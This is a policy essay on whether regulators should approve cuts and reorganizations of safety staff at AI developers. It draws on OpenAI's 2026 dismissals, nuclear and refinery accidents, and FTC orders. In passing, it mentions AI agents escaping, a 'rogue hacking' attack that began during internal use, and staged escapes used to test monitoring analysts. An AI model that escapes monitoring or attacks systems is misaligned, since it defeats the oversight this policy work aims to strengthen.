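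The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September a news site claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. While looking for the source of the leak, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR with its investigation. A week later OpenAI fired all three in separate meetings.

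OpenAI says the employees it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR they had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside group. The company had not approved the use of Signal, but its spokeswoman said this wasn't the only reason for the firings. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that OpenAI had also fired two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024.

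The three researchers call the reasons pretexts. They deny ever giving confidential information to outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. Balesni says OpenAI had authorized him to talk to Greenblatt. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job and that nobody put the reasons for his dismissal in writing. Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

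Neither side has published enough to prove its case. OpenAI's explanation of Wang's dismissal is hard to follow, because the spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. But a company that suspects a leak of its model designs can't easily publish the evidence, and employees can raise valid safety concerns and still mishandle secrets. A regulator with the investigation file could check whether OpenAI had treated other employees who used Signal the same way.

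Even if the dismissals were fully justified, OpenAI lost people who were doing safety work. Without deciding who was right about the leak, a regulator could ask who had taken over Korbak's work with METR and Balesni's work on keeping models' reasoning readable. It could also ask whether other staff had stopped talking to outside evaluators, a fear the researchers expressed in their open letter (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

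Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October with 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). They wanted answers by 13 November, but no public reply has surfaced. The letter also cites a New York Times report that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If that account is right, the most useful early sign of trouble was a warning from staff, which would not appear on an organization chart.

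On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They will receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The dismissed researchers consider this a retreat from Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the assessors can't read the company's internal chat and that none of the projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The assessors could still find failures that staff missed, but they will mostly study models, so they might not notice if a safety team lost half its people.

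### Whether the rule should cover individual dismissals

A company can remove a safety function by dismissing one person, such as the only employee who can design biological tests. Dismissing the most outspoken members of a team could also silence the rest.

But requiring prior approval for every dismissal would make the regulator rule on employment disputes. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. A safety regulator has no particular skill at judging such a dispute, and if the accusation were true, requiring the company to keep her at work for eight weeks would be unfair to her colleagues. Developers might also avoid creating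 safety posts if they could never dismiss the people in them.

British nuclear licences deal with this through separate conditions for individuals and for the organization. When someone in a safety role is replaced, the Office for Nuclear Regulation mainly applies Licence Condition 12, which requires suitably qualified people in those roles. It uses Condition 36 to check for any wider effect on the organization. An inspector can therefore assess whether the new person is competent and whether anything else has changed, without judging why the previous one left.

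Senior posts may need more protection, and American privacy enforcement offers a model. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, reached a settlement with Facebook that included a $5 billion penalty. Under the settlement order, Facebook had to appoint compliance officers for its privacy program, with the approval of an independent committee of its board. Only that committee, not Mark Zuckerberg, could remove them. They also had to certify compliance to the FTC separately from him.

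The order protected these officers from dismissal, but not from budget cuts or losing their staff. It also couldn't guarantee that the program worked. In 2023 the FTC proposed tighter restrictions, alleging that an independent assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the program.

A hypothetical AI licence could combine the two approaches. The developer could dismiss most safety staff at once, but would have to tell the regulator within a few days who was taking over their work. If a dismissed employee was the only person qualified for a task, the developer would have to stop whatever depended on that task until someone else qualified could do it. Dismissing the head of safety or the monitoring lead would require approval from an independent board committee. The developer could suspend them on full pay and cut off their access to secrets while the committee decided. Under these rules, OpenAI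 could have fired Balesni, Korbak and Wang on the same day, but would have had to tell the regulator within the week who was taking over their work.

### What whistleblower law does instead

Whistleblower law bars employers from retaliating against people who report wrongdoing or danger. Its usual weakness in AI is that it covers reports of illegal conduct, and many risks that worry safety staff aren't illegal. Sayidali and colleagues describe how Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage, without a court order.

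California's SB 53 goes further by covering reports of a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, whether or not the developer has broken a law. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who noticed a dangerous result might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

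The three researchers probably held jobs that the law covers, but it protects only reports to particular recipients, such as the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. An outside nonprofit isn't one of them. Balesni's discussions with an executive might count as a protected report, but his messages to Greenblatt probably wouldn't.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover contractors and former employees as well. It would protect reports of security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

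Stronger whistleblower protection would help a regulator by making staff more willing to talk to it, but it can't replace a duty to maintain the safety function. A whistleblower case depends on why the company fired someone, and it can take years. If a monitoring analyst resigns from exhaustion, the position is vacant even though nobody has retaliated.

### Indicators and responses

ONR lists signs of financial strain for its inspectors, including persistent staff shortages, late maintenance, safety improvements that lack resources, people who stay too long in jobs they aren't fully qualified for, and headcount cuts that don't match the work. Inspectors who notice these signs should find out whether there is another explanation. For example, a post may be empty because few people in the country can do the job. If the explanation isn't good enough, inspectors escalate the matter, even when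 a parent company or another outside body controls the budget.

An AI regulator could adapt this method, using agreed warning levels to avoid arguing each case from scratch. The levels below are hypothetical, and crossing one would start an inquiry but wouldn't prove a breach.

| Indicator | Warning level | Regulator's response |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancy in a protected post | More than four weeks | Ask who is doing the work; after 12 weeks, treat the vacancy as a cut |
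| Departures from one safety function, for any reason | 15% in 12 months | Interview those who left and those who stayed |
| Loss of the only person qualified for a task | Notice of resignation or dismissal | Stop the tests or releases that depend on the task until there is cover |
| Unqualified or temporary person in a senior safety post | More than three months | Require a date for a permanent appointment |
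| Computing power delivered to safety staff | Below the protected share in any month | Inspect usage records and refused requests; order the shortfall made up next quarter |
| Workload | Overtime above six hours a week for four weeks, or required work above available hours | Limit releases until the team catches up |
| AI agents per monitoring analyst | Up by half since the last review | Require a staged escape; limit the number of agents if analysts miss it |
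| Agreed safety improvements with no staff or budget | Any that is 30 days old | Require a named owner and a deadline |
| Written safety warnings from staff | No written answer within 14 days | Ask the board committee to answer, and interview the person who gave the warning |
| Dismissal of someone who recently objected to a release | Within six months of the objection | Read the investigation file; tell the employee about whistleblower protections |

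Some of these figures are easy to manipulate. A company could fill a vacancy on paper with someone who already has a full-time job, or tell staff not to record overtime. The regulator should compare records that different people keep. If payroll lists ten monitoring analysts but only six have opened a log in the past month, the other four are probably doing other work.

The regulator should also interview managers and staff separately, as it does when it judges an application. Board members can say whether they would delay a project over a staffing problem, but a tester's account of when the board last did so is more useful.

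A regulator could also check a function directly by replaying an old incident. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in October 2026 that it ran its new monitors on the Hugging Face breach and they flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. This is encouraging, but OpenAI chose the test and already knew what the attack looked like. The test would be more convincing if an outsider ran it using an incident the monitoring staff had never seen. It should also include the people who respond to alerts, since staff noticed the message board in May and the attack still followed.

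### Halting a change and restoring what it removed

A regulator with the power to halt changes could stop a plan to move 40 people over six months, but not three dismissals that all happen at 2 p.m. on the same day. Once a change is complete, the regulator has to order the developer to restore what it removed.

A developer can restore a safety team's decision right, reporting line or share of the company's chips within days. It can reopen a post just as quickly, but it can't order the person who held it to come back. Former employees may have joined a competitor or may no longer trust the company. The regulator could require the developer to offer them their old jobs, hire replacements by a deadline and borrow specialists from an outside firm in the meantime. A court in a whistleblower case may be able to order a company to reinstate a dismissed employee, but the employee must be willing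 to return.

Twitter is the best-known example of this problem. In May 2022 it agreed to an FTC order and a $150 million penalty for targeting ads with phone numbers and email addresses it had collected for security. The order required a comprehensive privacy and security program, run by qualified employees and regularly assessed by outsiders. Elon Musk bought the company that October and laid off about half of its roughly 7,500 employees a week later. Within days, the heads of privacy, information security and compliance resigned.

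The order didn't require Twitter to get the FTC's approval for the layoffs. The FTC said it was following events "with deep concern", demanded documents and questioned former employees under oath. Government lawyers later told a court that the departures had left parts of the privacy program with no one in charge. In November 2023 the court refused the company's request to end the order, but by the end of 2024 the FTC had announced no penalty for the layoffs.

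The order still had some effect. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, told Congress in 2024 that veteran security employees had stopped outside writers from getting the direct access to company systems that Musk wanted them to have. A legal duty can strengthen the position of the remaining staff if enough of them stay. A prior approval rule would have let the FTC examine the layoffs before they happened, but it could not have stopped the three executives from resigning.

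### Conditions, fines and lawsuits

When a developer can't restore a function quickly, the regulator can reduce the function's workload. If Ashdown has only enough testers for three releases a year, it may make no more than three. This protects the public during the months it takes to hire people and gives the company a strong reason to hire them. The condition should also cover internal use, where the attack on Hugging Face began. A developer short of monitoring analysts should run fewer AI agents, even if it has no release planned.

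Regulators need to be able to impose such limits before a catastrophe is imminent. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development only over an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for defiance. Leaving a third of a testing team's posts empty makes a catastrophe harder to prevent, but few courts would call the risk imminent. A licence could instead treat the shortage itself as a breach.

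Fines work only if they exceed what the company gains. If a developer leaves 12 protected posts empty for a year, and each would have cost $1 million in pay and computing, it saves $12 million. Under New York's $1 million limit for a first violation, it would still be $11 million ahead. A fine could start from the amount saved and increase for each month the posts stay empty. The fine shouldn't apply to a company that has tried hard to recruit and has meanwhile reduced its releases, because that company hasn't gained anything by the delay.

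On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and misled people about its safeguards. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. He is also seeking secure testing, monitoring systems and penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Bonk's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The total penalty could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations.

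Bonta blames the attack on an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July. The court hasn't ruled. If Bonta wins, a judge could require better monitoring and perhaps the staff to run it, but the case began four months after the attack and could take years. A licensing regulator could have asked about the missing monitoring when employees first complained.

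Revoking a developer's licence would be the most severe penalty and sometimes the least safe, because a developer that lost its income might dismiss the people who monitor the models already in use. Before revoking a licence, the regulator would therefore have to make sure that someone would keep monitoring those models or shut them down.

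## Deciding whether prior approval is worth its cost

Ashdown's merger would take about 17 months from the first talks with the regulator to the last review, and would occupy directors, testers and inspectors. That effort makes sense only if reorganizations sometimes damage safety and a regulator's review prevents some of the damage. There is fairly good evidence, mostly from refineries and power stations, that badly managed cuts can be dangerous, but the evidence that official approval makes them less dangerous is much weaker.

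### Whether cuts and reorganizations harm safety

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without draining any, and faulty instruments did not show how full it was. The tower overflowed, and the explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), draws on 370 interviews and more than 30,000 documents and traces the disaster to cost-cutting and reorganization as well as broken equipment.

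Amoco, which owned the refinery until it merged with BP in 1999, had a central group for process safety (preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases) that reported to a senior vice president. After the merger, BP disbanded the group and left most of its work to the individual businesses. This saved money, but the investigators concluded that it weakened process safety and cut the function's link to senior refining executives. BP's policy required a safety review of organizational changes, but managers mostly discussed them informally instead.

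BP wanted cuts of 25 percent after the merger and another 25 percent in 2005. Merritt (2007), who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, told Congress that the refinery lost nearly three-quarters of its training posts. In 1999 BP went from two control board operators to one for a pair of neighbouring units, one of which later exploded. Two years later it gave the remaining operator a third unit to oversee.

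The dates make the end of Amoco's group a less clear warning about dissolving AI safety teams. According to a 2002 BP study that the investigators cite, the refinery's maintenance spending fell by 41 percent between 1992 and 1999. Amoco owned the refinery for most of that time and still had its central group, which evidently couldn't protect the maintenance budget. The investigators also worked backwards from an explosion, and BP's other American refineries, where it also decentralized safety, had no disaster on this scale.

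Other collections of accidents have the same limitation. *Organisational Change Management* (Tait and Whitehead, 2017) describes several accidents that followed poorly managed changes. At Tokaimura in Japan, a uranium processing company restructured under commercial pressure in 1998, which increased the workload of a specialist crew. The crew then lost its most experienced member to illness. A year after the restructuring, workers bypassed safety controls and set off a nuclear chain reaction, and three of them developed acute radiation syndrome. Cases like this explain how a reorganization can do harm but not how often it happens, because reorganizations that go well are rarely written up.

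Northeast Utilities, an electricity company in New England, shows how damage can build up over a decade without a disaster. In the mid-1980s it set out to become a low-cost supplier, which meant spending less on its expensive nuclear plants. MacAvoy and Rosenthal report in *The Strategic Destruction of Northeast Utilities* (2001) that managers met many of their savings targets while employees, regulators and the public objected. In 1996 the NRC kept the company's three Millstone reactors shut, and the company later broke up and auctioned its power stations.

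MacAvoy and Rosenthal's *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety* describes earnings, share prices and executive pay improving while operational failures got worse. They argue that managers took this risk because shareholders, customers and the public would bear most of the loss if it went wrong. An AI developer's executives could face a similar temptation, since a smaller safety team saves money right away and the consequences may come after they have left.

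Bruce Kenyon, whom the company hired in 1996 to rescue Millstone, denied that cost-cutting caused the plant's decline. He told Nuclear Engineering International that Millstone's resources were in line with the rest of the industry, and he blamed ineffective leadership and inefficient processes. Kenyon worked for the company, but he also had firsthand knowledge of the plant. Cost-cutting and poor management could both have contributed, because a budget that is adequate for a well-run plant may not be enough for one with a backlog of neglected work.

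The best statistical evidence, however, suggests that commercial pressure doesn't make nuclear operators cut corners on safety. After several states deregulated electricity markets, utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent companies that had to compete on price. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared how safety changed at these reactors with how it changed over the same years at reactors that weren't sold. The sold reactors did slightly better, with fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions, fewer unplanned power changes and less radiation exposure for workers.

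Hausman suggests that competition gave owners a stronger reason to avoid trouble, because a shut-down reactor earns nothing. She acknowledges that the estimates are noisy because unsafe events are rare, and that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe.

Researchers disagree about whether safety improved, though neither side claims that it got worse. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of this research. They found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in a two-page *Comment*.

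Hausman studied sales of reactors, so her results don't show what happens when an owner dismisses half its inspectors. All the reactors also had the same strict regulator, which could close them. She warns that the result might not hold under weaker regulation, or at a plant about to close, where the owner has no future profits to protect. A study on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website, covering American aviation and railways and British nuclear power, concluded that deregulation was compatible with a reasonable safety record, but that mergers, contracting and downsizing caused problems.

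This evidence doesn't suggest that every cut is dangerous. Much seems to depend on whether unsafe work costs the company money soon enough to matter. A reactor with a serious fault stops producing electricity, but a poorly tested AI model can go on sale on schedule and earn as much as a well-tested one, at least until something goes wrong. A regulator could change that by limiting releases when testing falls short, so Hausman's explanation supports release limits at least as strongly as it supports approval of reorganizations.

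### Whether a regulator's review prevents the harm

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board judged that the Texas City disaster would have been less likely if BP had reviewed its changes to personnel, policy and organization. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required companies to review changes to chemicals, equipment and procedures, but not to personnel, policy or organization. In 2007 the board asked OSHA to also require reviews of mergers, reorganizations, downsizing and budget cuts.

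That recommendation was for a review by the company, which is less demanding than getting a regulator's approval. The refinery's experience suggests an internal review may not be enough. BP formally assessed the effect of giving its control board operators more duties, but it didn't implement the findings effectively. A regulator with approval power could have refused the extra duties until BP acted on the findings. The regulator would have needed an inspector to read the assessment and return to check that BP had done so.

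Since 2017, California has required oil refineries to assess certain organizational changes in advance, including staff cuts and increases in employees' responsibilities. The refinery manager must certify the assessment, but the company doesn't need the state's approval to go ahead. Researchers could test the rule by comparing leaks and fires at Californian refineries with those in other states before and after 2017, much as Hausman compared reactors. They would have to separate the rule's effects from those of the other refinery safety requirements California introduced at the same time.

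The nuclear rules don't provide a clean test either. Northeast Utilities was subject to the American rule on quality assurance programs throughout Millstone's decline, and the rule didn't prevent the decline. But the rule covers commitments about audits and inspections, and much of what went wrong at Millstone was poor maintenance and leadership. In Britain, inspectors made British Energy stop its staff cuts in 1999, and no disaster followed. But they had already judged that the stations were in no immediate danger, so there might not have been a disaster even if the cuts had continued.

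None of this evidence isolates the effect of requiring approval for reorganizations. Tait and Whitehead recommend the British nuclear model to other industries, but they base this on accidents elsewhere and don't compare accident rates with and without the rule.

An AI regulator wouldn't quickly learn whether prior approval is worth its cost by trying it. Suppose six licensed developers would each have a serious incident once every ten years on average, and approval halved that rate. Over five years, the expected number of incidents would fall from 3 to 1.5. If incidents occurred independently, there would still be about a 19 percent chance of three or more with the rule, and about a 20 percent chance of one or none without it. Five years of results could easily mislead the regulator about whether the rule works.

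### How much harm approval would have to prevent

Even without a measured effect, we can work out how effective approval would need to be to justify its cost. Suppose Ashdown wants to cut 12 safety posts that each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing. A 60-day wait would delay savings worth about $2 million. If the application and the regulator's review cost another $3 million, the total cost would be $5 million.

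The Texas City disaster caused more than $1.5 billion in financial losses, not counting the deaths. If an AI accident cost the same, approval would pay for itself by preventing one accident in every 300 such applications ($1.5 billion ÷ $5 million). That rate seems achievable for plans to dissolve the only team that watches a company's AI agents, but very unlikely for plans to rename the team.

The total burden therefore depends mainly on how many changes need approval. At Texas City, a process safety manager and four coordinators oversaw a system that handled 1,500 to 2,000 changes a year, most of them presumably technical. That is up to 500 for each coordinator, or about two every working day, on top of their other duties. Investigators found that people at the refinery habitually treated safety paperwork as a box-ticking exercise. An AI regulator that reviewed every transfer and vacancy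 could expect the same from developers, and perhaps from its own staff.

### Objections to requiring approval

Regulators may not know enough to judge the applications. OSHA had few inspectors trained to do complex process safety inspections, and before the explosion at Texas City it had carried out only one planned process safety inspection there, in 1998. An AI regulator would find it even harder to hire qualified staff, because people who understand frontier models can earn far more at the companies that build them.

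Judging a reorganization takes less technical knowledge than judging a model. An inspector doesn't need to understand how a model was trained to notice that nobody has taken over the power to suspend a test, or that 13 people have been assigned the work of 18. But some questions do require expertise, such as whether new software can replace four testers. A regulator without experts would have to hire outsiders or trust the developer. If it could do neither, it would mostly be checking that the application was complete.

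A second worry is that prior approval protects bad structures as well as good ones. When Kenyon took over at Millstone, he brought in teams from three other utilities, one for each reactor, and temporarily put them in charge of key management functions. The head of one team received the full authority of a company officer. If a regulator had needed two months to approve each new reporting line, the rescue would have started later. Similarly, once a regulator had accepted Texas City's decentralized structure, BP would have needed permission to replace it with a better one.

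Requiring approval only for changes that weaken safety, as the American nuclear rule does, reduces this problem, but many changes improve one thing and weaken another. Merging two teams might let testers see a model eight weeks earlier but put them under a boss with a release deadline. In such cases the regulator must be able to approve the change within days when the evidence is good. It should also allow temporary changes in an emergency. If an AI agent escaped on Saturday, the developer should be able to move its safeguards engineers to monitoring that night and explain the move to the regulator on Monday.

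Approval could also blur responsibility. After an accident, the chief executive could point out that the regulator had reviewed and approved the new structure. The regulator might be slow to reopen the case because it was reluctant to admit that it had approved a mistake.

The law can keep responsibility clear by making the developer answerable for adequate safety work whatever the regulator has approved, as British nuclear licences do. An executive could also certify the plan personally, as California's refinery managers must. Responsibility can be just as unclear without a regulator. A report to BP's chief executive on the refining business in 2004 praised its progress on safety but left out the three major incidents and three deaths at Texas City that year. An application that named the person responsible for each task might have made such omissions less likely. The regulator's reluctance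 to reverse its own decision is harder to fix, although it could assign the later review to officials who had no part in that decision.

The strongest objection to prior approval is that it intrudes on management without measuring results. The public needs developers to catch dangerous capabilities and escaped agents. Officials have little reason to care who reports to whom at a developer that catches them, and a clear reporting structure doesn't protect the public if the developer misses them.

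For rare disasters, however, the most visible safety results can mislead. BP's Texas City refinery had a very low rate of personal injuries, which reassured executives while the risk of an explosion grew. The refinery's computer records contained a better indicator. In more than three-quarters of startups during the five years before the explosion, liquid in the tower involved had risen above the range of its level gauge. An AI regulator could act on similar early signs without having to approve reorganizations.

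With measurement alone, the regulator learns of a loss only after it has happened, and rebuilding can be slow. At Millstone, part of the recovery was checking and correcting the records of how two of the reactors were configured, which took about 600 people two years and cost more than $500 million. Prior approval is most useful where waiting for bad results would mean losing people or knowledge that the company couldn't quickly replace. Where the regulator can test a function directly and the developer can restore it within days, measurement is probably the better choice.

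### How long OpenAI would have waited in 2026

AI companies also object that they change too quickly for prior approval to work. In 2026 alone, OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February, merged its safety teams into research in July, and changed the leadership of Preparedness at the end of that month.

Suppose a hypothetical rule had applied to all three, and OpenAI had filed the July changes on 10 July, when Wired reported the merger, and on 31 July. With a review of 20 working days, OpenAI could have carried out the merger on 7 August and the Preparedness change on 28 August. With a 60-day review, the dates would have been 8 September and 29 September. If the two July periods overlap, OpenAI would have had a change under review for this much of the year:

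| Changes covered | 20 working days | 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 77 days (21%) | 141 days (39%) |
| Only the two in July | 49 days (13%) | 81 days (22%) |

These waits are less disruptive than they sound, because the company could keep training, testing and releasing models under its existing structure. But for a company with six major releases a year, a 60-day wait is about as long as the time between releases, so a team merger meant to help with one model might not take effect until the next.

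The overlap in July would have been a bigger problem than the length of either review. OpenAI would have filed the Preparedness change a week before the shorter review of the merger ended, or more than five weeks before the longer one ended. Officials would have had to judge a change to an organization whose basic structure was still undecided. They could reasonably have asked OpenAI to withdraw both applications and submit one plan, which would have restarted the review period.

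A delay might also help by discouraging frequent reorganization. Texas City had nine plant managers between 1997 and the investigation, five of them from 2001 to 2003. Weeks before the explosion, consultants told the refinery's leaders that they had never seen so many leadership changes in such a short time, and that the turnover made it hard to manage safety. If a developer knew each major change would take at least a month, it might combine several into one well-planned change. But it might also put off a change it badly needed, and an outsider would have trouble telling which had happened.

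### Comparing the forms of control

| Form of control | Cost | Speed | Likely evasion | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | High: a full application and specialist reviewers | Slow, and open-ended unless the law sets a deadline | Promising little; splitting changes; letting posts stay empty | The reasons, evidence and staff objections, before the change |
| Notice with a waiting period | Moderate: officials read every notice but investigate only a few | A known wait, unless the regulator intervenes | Vague notices; filing when officials are busy | The plan, before the change, with details on request |
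| Publication | Low: the company updates a document | No wait | Vague descriptions; late updates | What the company tells everyone, plus any corrections from staff |
| No control | None at first, but possibly high if someone has to rebuild the function | No wait | Nothing to evade | Press reports, leaks and accidents |

The column on what the regulator learns may matter most, since managers often know about dangers that outsiders can't see. In 2002 BP learned from an internal study that there were serious concerns about a major accident at Texas City, where more than 80 hydrocarbon releases had occurred in two years. A published organization chart wouldn't have revealed those concerns, but a regulator considering an application to cut staff could have found them by demanding every recent safety study.

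Prior approval is the better choice when a mistake could cause severe harm before anyone had time to correct it, as the changes in Category 1 of the draft AI licence could. For example, a developer that removed the head of safety's power to delay a release could restore it in a day, but it couldn't take back the weights of a dangerous model released in the meantime. Approval also needs an accepted baseline and enough qualified officials to answer on time. Without those officials, the regulator would either hold up harmless changes or approve dangerous ones without reading them.

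For most other significant changes, notice with a waiting period offers a better balance. It suits a merger that might weaken testers' independence, or a large cut that the developer could reverse by hiring. Officials can let most notices pass and concentrate on the few that look wrong, as long as they can extend the wait when a company's answers are incomplete. It would also suit a new regulator, which could learn how developers are organized before deciding which changes need stricter review. But the waiting period only delays changes, with no benefit, if officials don't read the notices.

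Publication makes sense when there is no licensing regulator, as in the United States today, or when a developer's models are too limited to cause severe harm. It works best if the law specifies what the company must describe and protects employees who report false descriptions. Publication also adds little work when combined with stronger controls, provided the company can withhold details that would help an attacker.

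Regulators should not control changes that affect safety only remotely, such as a new team name. They might not need to control larger changes either if outsiders could reliably test whether each safety function worked and a failed test immediately stopped releases. Developers would then lose money when their safety work declined, much as reactor owners do when a plant shuts down. Tests of monitoring and safeguards might become good enough for this, but tests of alignment research probably won't.

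A regulator could start by requiring approval for a short list of changes, then adjust the list using its own records. If it had received 40 applications of one type and had never refused one or required an amendment, it would have good reason to require only notice and a waiting period for that type. Even then, the true share of applications that needed correcting could plausibly be as high as 7 percent, and some companies might have dropped bad plans because they expected a refusal. The regulator should therefore keep examining a random sample of these plans after the change, and require approval again if it finds plans it would have refused.
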